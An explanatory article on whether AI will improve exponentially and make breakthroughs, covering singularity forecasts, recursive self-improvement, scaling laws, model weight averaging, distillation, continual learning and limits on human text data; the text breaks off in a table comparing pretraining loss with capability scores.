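# Whether digital intelligence will grow exponentially and make breakthroughs, and the argument that its roots in human collective intelligence hold it back

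## What the two sides claim

A digital intelligence is a learned system whose knowledge is stored as numbers, so anyone who has the numbers can copy it exactly to other hardware. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians and engineers, and more recently some company heads, have expected such machines to improve exponentially or faster, and to make major discoveries as they do. Others argue that the machines will carry human habits of thought with them and stay tied to a slow social process, because people wrote most of the text that the models learn from and built up the knowledge in it together over thousands of years.

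### How these systems learn

A *neural network* turns numbers that represent an input into numbers that represent an output by multiplying and adding them in many successive layers. The *weights* are the adjustable multipliers. A large model has many billions of them, and they store everything it has learned.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of mostly human-written text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every word fragment). The training program then computes the *loss*, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 for a probability of one half, 3 for one eighth, and 0 for full certainty. The program adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this across trillions of words. *Pretraining loss*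 is the average loss on text the model has not seen, and a lower value means better predictions.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar attempts more likely. This doesn't require worked answers, but it does require a *verifier*, a way of checking whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program test. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between pretraining, which rewards resemblance to what people wrote, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task.

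### The expectation as a chain

The optimistic case has five steps, and any of them can hold while the next one fails:

1. Computing power grows exponentially.
2. Capability rises with computing power.
3. Copies of a model pool what they learn.
4. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
5. Breakthroughs follow, in AI and then in other fields.

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposed a mechanism. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine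 in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He also described how this could fail to happen. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway improvement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extended the claim to technology in general. He argued that when one method of computing reaches its limits, another replaces it, and he counted the integrated circuit as the fifth such method.

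The record supports the first step, exponential growth in computing, though people have had to keep putting more work into it. Kurzweil calculates that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. But The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that the number of researchers needed to double chip density has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects AI to help sustain its own growth, because the money it earns funds more data centres and robots may one day build them.

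The plainest difference between digital systems and people is that digital systems can be copied. Many identical models can each learn something different and then merge the changes to their weights. This ability is central to the argument made by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

The fourth step could turn steady growth into something faster. If the loop closed completely, an AI system would design and train its own successor without people, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave investors a numerical example in a November 2026 video that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model takes 100 units of computing power to train, a discovery that Brown calls a 4x "compute multiplier" would let 25 units do the same job, or let 100 units do what would have taken 400. Two such discoveries together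 would let 100 units do the work of 1,600. Brown expects Anthropic's model Claude to eventually find these multipliers by itself, and at an increasing rate.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. On a standing test, in which the model must make a small training program run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. People set the goal in each case, and Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals for itself. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) likewise reported that humans still selected the research goals and validated the results.

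None of this proves that the feedback loop is self-sustaining. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of how an intelligence explosion would unfold, finds that the recent wave of AI-written mathematics makes the feedback more concrete but does not establish that it is strong enough to sustain runaway growth. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith asks whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

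As for the last step, Altman predicted in June 2025 that the following year would likely bring systems with novel insights, and it did. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), recounts how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But mathematics needs no laboratory. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, and replied that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The Korea Times gives a historical example from the Manhattan Project, where Los Alamos, home to the famous physicists, accounted for about 4% of the cost and the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. This serious objection applies wherever the machines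 got their knowledge.

### Four shapes of growth

People use "exponential" loosely, so some numbers help. Each column below starts at 1 and follows its own rule.

| Step | Linear: add 1 | Exponential: double | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | S-shaped: nearly double at first, with a ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
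| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 19.2 |

The last column shows S-shaped growth, in which a quantity x increases by x(1 − x/20) at each step. At step 2 the exponential column is at 4 and the S-shaped one is at 3.7, too small a difference to detect in noisy real data. Anthropic concedes that its own exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but says it has not yet seen one bend.

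A feedback loop can produce more than one of these shapes. In Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), computing power V is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about building computers, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential. If knowledge instead grows as dW/dt = Wᵃ, with the exponent a above 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the literal sense. Kurzweil rejected that outcome because matter and energy are finite, and held that the data fit an exponential whose rate itself grows exponentially. If a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. The forecast therefore depends on the exponent as well as on whether AI helps to build AI, and Bloom's finding about chips is a reason to doubt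 that the exponent is high.

The second gap is between AI's inputs and its outputs. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If resources double at each step, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, their base-2 logarithm rises by only one each time, from 0 to 6. Kelly had objected in 2017 that he could find exponential growth only in AI's inputs. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence about the outputs, Kurzweil replied that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive linearly. Altman accepts much the same arithmetic but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

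Both sides can be right, since they measure different things. Inputs are also no longer the only thing growing exponentially. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. Williams reports that, at 50% success on certain software tasks, the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Whether a doubling of task length counts as a doubling of intelligence or as one more equal step depends partly on how intelligence is measured.

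### The counter-argument is two claims

Critics often run together two claims that stand or fall separately.

The first argument is that models learn from human output and so inherit its patterns and blind spots. The pretraining loss penalises a model for departing from what a person would have written next, so an idea nobody has had yet counts as a bad prediction. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has made a well-known version of this argument. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) gives a moderate version. It says current models are extraordinarily good at recombining existing knowledge, but doubts that this amounts to reframing a field. As a test, it proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity.

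If AI is limited by what it inherits from human collective intelligence, running it faster or making more copies will not remove the limit. Vinge raised this point in 1993 when he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's experience, run at very high speed, would ever produce a human insight. The claim is weaker for models that also learn by reinforcement, because it describes pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right, whether or not any person would have written the answer, so the strength of the objection depends on how much of a model's ability comes from each kind of training.

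The second claim is that intelligence belongs to societies and accumulates slowly, so no single system can get far ahead. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the fullest recent case for it in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and not from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, as part of a system more intelligent than he was. They find the same pattern inside current models. When reinforcement learning rewards a model only for accurate reasoning, its written reasoning comes to resemble a debate among several points of view.

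But this supports only half of the claim. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single ascending mind, though they do not say that progress will be slow. They write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", and they describe agents that copy themselves, divide a task and recombine the results. A society of that kind could fit in a data centre. The claim that progress will be slow needs a separate argument, which the AI researcher François Chollet, among others, has offered.

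The two claims also challenge different parts of the enthusiasts' argument. The inheritance claim challenges the step from capability to breakthroughs. The social claim challenges the feedback loop, because a fast system would keep having to wait for the rest of the world. The inheritance claim does not apply to a program that learns Go purely by playing against itself, since it has no human games to inherit from, but the social claim might still apply to an AI scientist built in the same way. Neither claim implies that progress will stop. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments show at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of progress, not its direction.

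### What counts as a breakthrough

Much of the disagreement over whether AI can make discoveries comes from people judging different kinds of discovery. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a June 2025 commentary from the policy research organisation RAND, separates computational discoveries from conceptual ones. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of the computational kind, a huge advance on a hard problem that scientists already understood well. A conceptual discovery is an idea that people can grasp when it is explained in words and then build on. The commentary's examples are Darwin's natural selection, Einstein's account of gravity as curved spacetime, and the ring structure of benzene, which August Kekulé reached through a daydream of a snake eating its tail.

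The commentary doubted that AI would soon produce an indisputable case, because "useful" and even "novel" are partly matters of taste, though it named pure mathematics as the most likely place to start. Mathematical results from 2026 have removed some of that doubt. When a model settles a famous open problem, the answer is new, and mathematicians had already agreed that the problem mattered. That clarity depends on people having chosen the question.

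These cases fall into three grades of breakthrough. A *known-method* breakthrough solves a posed problem with tools that experts already had. A *new-method* breakthrough solves one with a method or construction that nobody had before. A *new-concept* breakthrough poses a question or introduces a concept that reorganises a field, as natural selection did. The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a similar scale for creativity in general: combining familiar ideas, exploring a given conceptual space, and changing the space itself. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) applies it to AI. Her scale matches the three grades only loosely, since a clever enough combination of familiar ideas can amount to a new method.

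That border is hard to draw in practice. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the families and graded the devices inside the proofs as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. Xie graded the central device in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that resist even approximate solution by computer, as new. A recurring pattern was harder to classify, in which a proof used an established theorem in a field where nobody seemed to have used it before. One proof, for example, applied a 2009 result about circuits to a conjecture in number theory. Xie identified no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians think about whole areas. That is some evidence about new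 concepts, but it is weaker than it looks, because Xie picked the families for the fame of the problems they address, and answers to old questions are a poor place to look for new questions.

It is also unclear how much the feedback loop needs the highest grade. Anthropic argues that in AI research, ideas as large as the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, work using known methods could drive the fourth step of the chain for a long time, and the inheritance claim could be true of physics without AI research slowing very much.

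## How digital copies pool what they learn

Digital computers use a lot of energy and are hard to manufacture, but Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that exact copying lets them learn in a way people can't. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

A company loads the same weights onto many machines and gives each machine different data. In each round, every copy calculates how its weights should change to fit the data it has just seen. The machines then average these changes, and every copy applies the average. Suppose one weight stands at 0.50 and three copies calculate changes of +0.06, −0.02 and +0.02. The average is +0.02, so all three set that weight to 0.52. They update every other weight the same way. The copies are now identical again, and each has weights shaped by data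 it never saw. In a lecture at Queen's University, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton compares the copies to a thousand students who each take one course and keep sharing their weights. After a few years, every student knows all thousand courses.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can work well or badly, depending on whether the networks started from the same weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a much lower loss on the full set of training images than either network alone. A likely explanation is that the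 same weight comes to serve different purposes in networks that started differently, so averaging combines unrelated values.

The shared starting point also makes it simple to combine what the copies learn. If copy k holds n_k of the n examples and calculates a change g_k, the pooled change is the sum of (n_k/n) × g_k. When each copy makes only one adjustment per round, this equals the change a single machine would calculate from all n examples. A thousand copies are then equivalent to one learner that reads a thousand times as fast, but they lack whatever a group of people gains from its members' differences. When McMahan and colleagues let each copy make many adjustments before averaging, the result only approximated that of a single learner, but their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication.

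### Mortal computation

People can't average their brains, because no two brains have matching connections. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, because the knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware dies. Analog chips, which calculate with continuously varying electrical quantities instead of ones and zeros, could work this way too. They could learn to use their own irregularities and would need very little power. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) proposes a learning method suited to such chips and predicts substantial energy savings. But nobody could simply copy the resulting program to millions of computers. In Hinton's view, digital machines also have the advantage that they can use backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight affects the loss, which scales much better than any method yet found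 for analog hardware.

A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger one to imitate it, which Hinton calls slow and painful. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by Singju Post, he gave a rough model of how a sentence passes on knowledge. The listener's brain predicts each word and changes most when the prediction fails, so "fish and cucumber" teaches the listener more than "fish and chips", which teaches almost nothing.

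### A sentence compared with an update

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second in very different languages. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the 17 languages in the study range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but those with more bits per syllable tend to be spoken more slowly, so they all carry nearly the same amount of information per second.

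In a 2026 podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits, or about one bit per weight.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A three-second sentence | 3 × 39 bits | 117 bits |
| One shared update | 10¹² weights × 1 bit | 10¹² bits |
| Update compared with sentence | 10¹² ÷ 117 | about 8.5 billion to 1 |
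| Time needed to speak the update | 10¹² ÷ 39 seconds | about 810 years |

This matches the "billions of times more efficiently" that Stellar Moments quotes from the Queen's lecture. But the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (June 2025) gives "millions of times", so Hinton's estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand.

A faster connection between brains might not help people much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who estimated how much information affects the outcome when people type, move, perceive or remember. They typically found about 10 bits per second, even though these activities use very different senses and muscles. Part of the limit therefore seems to be how fast people form and select their next action, which a faster connection wouldn't change.

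The trillion bits, however, measure the size of the message, which can be far larger than the amount of knowledge in it. Storing each weight with 16 bits instead of one would make the message 16 times as long even if no copy had learned anything more. McMahan and colleagues note that an update can never contain more information than the data used to compute it. At about six bits per word, the figure in Stellar Moments, a copy that reads 1,000 words between exchanges can contribute at most 6,000 bits, however many weights it changes. Ten thousand such copies can contribute at most 60 million bits, about one 17,000th of a trillion. That is still as much as 600,000 sentences of 100 bits each, so the advantage is very large, though smaller than Hinton's comparison implies.

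Experiments also show that machines can learn almost as well while sending much less data. In *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging*, Kamp, Adilova and colleagues (2018) cut communication by a factor of about ten compared with methods that average models on a fixed schedule, with virtually no change in predictive performance. The number of bits in a message also doesn't measure how useful it is. A scientist can put the result of ten years' work into one sentence, while much of a batch of web text repeats what a model has already learned.

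### How much each copy learns

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objected in his 2023 blog post *Mortal Komputation* that pooling helps only if each copy learns enough from what it sees. Researchers call the amount a model learns from each experience its *sample efficiency*. If a model learns one ten-thousandth as much from an experience as a person does, then 10,000 copies, each with a different experience and with perfect pooling, would together learn only as much as one person learns from one experience.

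Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in 10,000 calculates a change of 0.06 to a weight and the others calculate no change, the shared weight moves by only 0.000006. Training has to repeat such a lesson many times, or count it more heavily in the average, before the lesson makes much difference.

Hinton's evidence against the objection is that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. This is good evidence that pooling produces broad knowledge, but it doesn't show that a copy learns much from a single page, because the companies had trillions of words to train on. They can make up for inefficient learning by supplying more examples when the training material is text, code or simulated tasks. The objection is strongest for rare diseases and expensive experiments, where there may be only a handful of cases to divide among the copies, and adding copies won't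 create more.

Models can learn quickly from very little information in their *context*, the text they are working from at that moment. A user can correct a model once and get a better answer straight away. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement disappears once the feedback leaves the context. This kind of learning doesn't change the weights, so copies can't share it by averaging their weights.

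### Distillation

Models that don't have matching weights can still share knowledge through *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The two can differ in size and design. Mortal systems depend on the same kind of imitation, but each example from a digital teacher can contain much more information.

Ordinary text shows a student model only which word came next. With 32,000 possible words, the number in Stellar Moments, that is at most 15 bits of information, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. A teacher model can supply its probability for every possible word. Hinton gives the example that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Shown a picture of a BMW, a teacher might give "garbage truck" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a million. Both answers are wrong, but the student can learn something about all three objects from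 the gap between the two probabilities.

Distillation trains the student to reduce a loss. To compute the loss, a program multiplies the teacher's probability for each possible word by −log q, where q is the student's probability for that word, and adds up the results. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Human teaching is like distillation with most of the probabilities missing, because a pupil hears the word the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were. Even with all the probabilities, distillation is slower than copying weights because the student has to train on many examples. The student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes.

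### What happens after release

Companies do most of this pooling before they release a model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a frontier model's weights stay frozen once it is in use. Praising a chatbot doesn't change them, and when Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says that weeks to months pass between a provider's updates. If a million copies of a frozen model solve a million different problems today, no copy's weights improve. The copies can leave notes for one another, but they are then communicating through language, as people do, though much faster.

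One reason for freezing the weights is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites weights that held older knowledge. The brain seems to avoid this by dividing the work between two regions. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. Another reason for freezing the weights is that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from every conversation.

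Changing a model's weights takes computing time, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers it more important that the change invalidates safety reviews, performance tests and outside approvals, which all apply to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes confining learning to changes that provably leave the released file as it was. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect interviewed in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, makes a similar point about trust, saying that users expect a model that worked yesterday to work today.

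*Continual learning* means learning after release without losing earlier knowledge. Informed people disagreed about how soon it would arrive. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Published research hasn't reached that point, but it has produced partial solutions. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory network that changes its weights whenever something surprising happens. Google's Nested Learning method updates different parts of a network at different speeds. A prototype beat a standard Transformer on language and common-sense tests, but IBM reports that Goodhart thinks the results don't solve forgetting.

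*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several approaches on task sequences where new subjects appear and facts go out of date. Methods that changed only the model's prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning that continued as new tasks arrived handled changed facts best but was sensitive to errors in the reward. The results suggest that continual learning is several problems that need different kinds of update. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with a verifier can improve how agents use stored experience, which is a reason to develop memory and weight updates together.

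Continual learning wouldn't automatically extend pooling to models in use, and some versions of it work against pooling. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a small set of add-on weights, which a second network generates and updates from a compact record of the user's behaviour. The copies then differ by design, and the add-ons can stay on the user's device, so other copies don't benefit from them.

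Companies could try to merge what different copies learn, since the copies share a base model. McMahan and colleagues developed a method for averaging model weights so that phones could learn from photos and typing without sending the raw data to a central server. A company that used this method with a frontier model would still have to prevent forgetting and corruption, and test the merged weights after every round. Averaging is quick, so the time needed for testing would probably limit how often the copies could pool what they had learned.

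## How computing power becomes capability, and how fast

Copies of a model can pool their updates, so a company with twice as many chips can do roughly twice as much training in the same time. It is harder to establish how much the extra training improves the model, and people who accept the same measurements still disagree about whether to call the growth exponential.

### Chips, money and time

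Engineers measure the computing used in training by the number of operations, each a single addition or multiplication. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It found that the speed of leading AI chips had grown far more slowly, by about 1.4-fold a year. That is about the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

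Training compute therefore grows mostly because developers use more chips and run them for longer, so AI need not stall when Moore's law ends. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while chips get 1.35 times faster. If chips stopped improving, it would still grow 3.3-fold a year for as long as somebody paid for it.

Money is the tighter limit. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a $100 million run would cost $8 billion in five years and more than $600 billion in ten. Unless AI's earnings grow almost as fast, as Altman hopes they will, spending growth has to slow well before then.

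These trends rest mostly on outsiders' estimates, which the companies' own figures have begun to contradict. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included data the company had always kept secret. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. That includes some of the models that advanced the frontier. Epoch had estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Growth of 4.5-fold a year from there would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by late 2026, at least 40 times what those Claude models used.

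So some of the best models of 2026 came from training runs no more than about five times the size of GPT-4's. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, machine-generated training data and reinforcement learning all use it. The size of one training run has therefore become a poor guide to how much computing went into a model. Using the models also takes a growing amount of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how the company's researchers work with AI, reports that the median researcher's daily usage in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month.

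### A formula for diminishing returns

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its computing power. The best-known one comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, whose authors trained more than 400 models of different sizes. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model DeepMind built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

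L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*, the part that more weights and data can shrink. DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a bigger model leaves room for less data. With the best balance between the two, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the number of operations. The exponent's size is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70.

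In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit from the data points in DeepMind's charts and got different values, with α near 0.35 and β near 0.37. With these values, the cut is about 34%. The correction mattered to people planning training runs, but it didn't change the shape of the curve. Neither set of constants would predict the loss of a 2026 model, because it learns from different data by different methods.

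The table starts with a reducible loss of 1 and applies the original exponents. The last column also assumes that a model doing a long task starts with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, and that this chance falls in proportion to the reducible loss. These assumptions aren't part of the law.

| Computing power | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above | Steps in a task the model finishes half the time |
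|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 69 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 98 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 285 |

The third column shows diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in computing power costs ten times as much as the one before and brings a smaller improvement, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computing power. For the same reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that laboratories that gave up a large share of their computing power would lose less ground than one might expect. In the Chinchilla formula, halving the computing power raises the reducible loss by only 11%.

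The last column, however, grows by about 42% at every row, so its steps get larger. A model that makes mistakes half as often can finish tasks about twice as long, so task length can grow exponentially while the error rate falls slowly towards a floor. Real tasks are messier, since a model can notice a mistake and go back. But the example shows that diminishing returns in loss don't imply diminishing returns in usefulness.

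### Getting more from the same computing power

The compute multipliers that Brown expects Claude to find are a form of *algorithmic progress*, meaning any improvement in method that reaches the same capability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that such improvements cut the computing power needed about sixfold a year.

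Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Aaron Scher argued in the same month that the rate for catch-up models might be as high as 60-fold a year. A catch-up model reaches a level that someone else's model has already reached, so its makers know it can be done and can often train on the earlier model's outputs. The figure therefore measures how fast the computing power needed for an existing ability falls, and only indirectly indicates how fast new abilities arrive.

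Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower number by experiment. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

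Patel and Han give a good reason not to apply the small number to frontier models. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier run, and many of the best inventions of the period do little at that scale because they serve to stop very large runs from breaking down. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. On the other hand, data quality probably matters more to small models, which have no capacity to spare for bad data.

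The balance between algorithms and computing power as sources of progress seems to have changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study from 2024, found that methods had improved faster than Moore's law but that growth in computing power had contributed even more. Kaplan now thinks algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, and considers it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects faster gains as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so the balance may differ at other companies.

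### The supply of human text

The Chinchilla formula calls for more data as well as more weights, and the supply of human writing is limited. In 2019, GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, which Patel and Han estimate contained about 9 billion word fragments. By 2025, Alibaba was training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion fragments, and that companies would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032, a period that has now begun.

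If D stops growing, B/D^β becomes a second fixed part of the loss, which larger models can't reduce. With DeepMind's constants, this term is 0.066 at 36 trillion fragments and 0.036 at 300 trillion, so training on the rest of the world's text would lower the loss by only 0.03. This applies the formula far beyond the models DeepMind fitted it to, but it suggests that the limit on data would set in gradually.

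Companies can try to work around the limited supply of human text in three ways. They can train on the same text repeatedly, though Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, clean collection work less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They can filter text better, but this helps only up to a point when the supply is fixed. They can also have models write new training text, as all the big laboratories do. Patel and Han didn't test whether this synthetic data can replace human text, and they think the main source of pretraining progress will stall if it can't.

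Progress hasn't stalled so far. Pretraining loss at OpenAI fell faster in 2026 than in any earlier year on record. But OpenAI measures that loss on computer code, which is the easiest kind of text to manufacture because a machine can run it and discard what doesn't work. The figures are weaker evidence of progress in history or law, where there is no equivalent test.

### Loss and ability come apart

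*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports models' log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, on code from OpenAI's own codebase that they hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732. Pachocki says that models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and that nobody could have known in advance that the ability would appear there. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

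In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to automation, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

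The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the doubts about this curve. One concerns the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into fragments. The loss is an average per fragment, and OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has 100 fragments with an average loss of 0.9, the total is 90. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 90 longer fragments, an equally good model scores 1.0. Such a change could hide progress in 2024 and make the early years look too flat, but it couldn't have produced the steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks it's possible but unlikely that the shape is an artefact. Microsoft has since run its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokenizer, and got a loss of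 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A more basic problem is that the measurement stops before reinforcement learning starts. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. These are the figures as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
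| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
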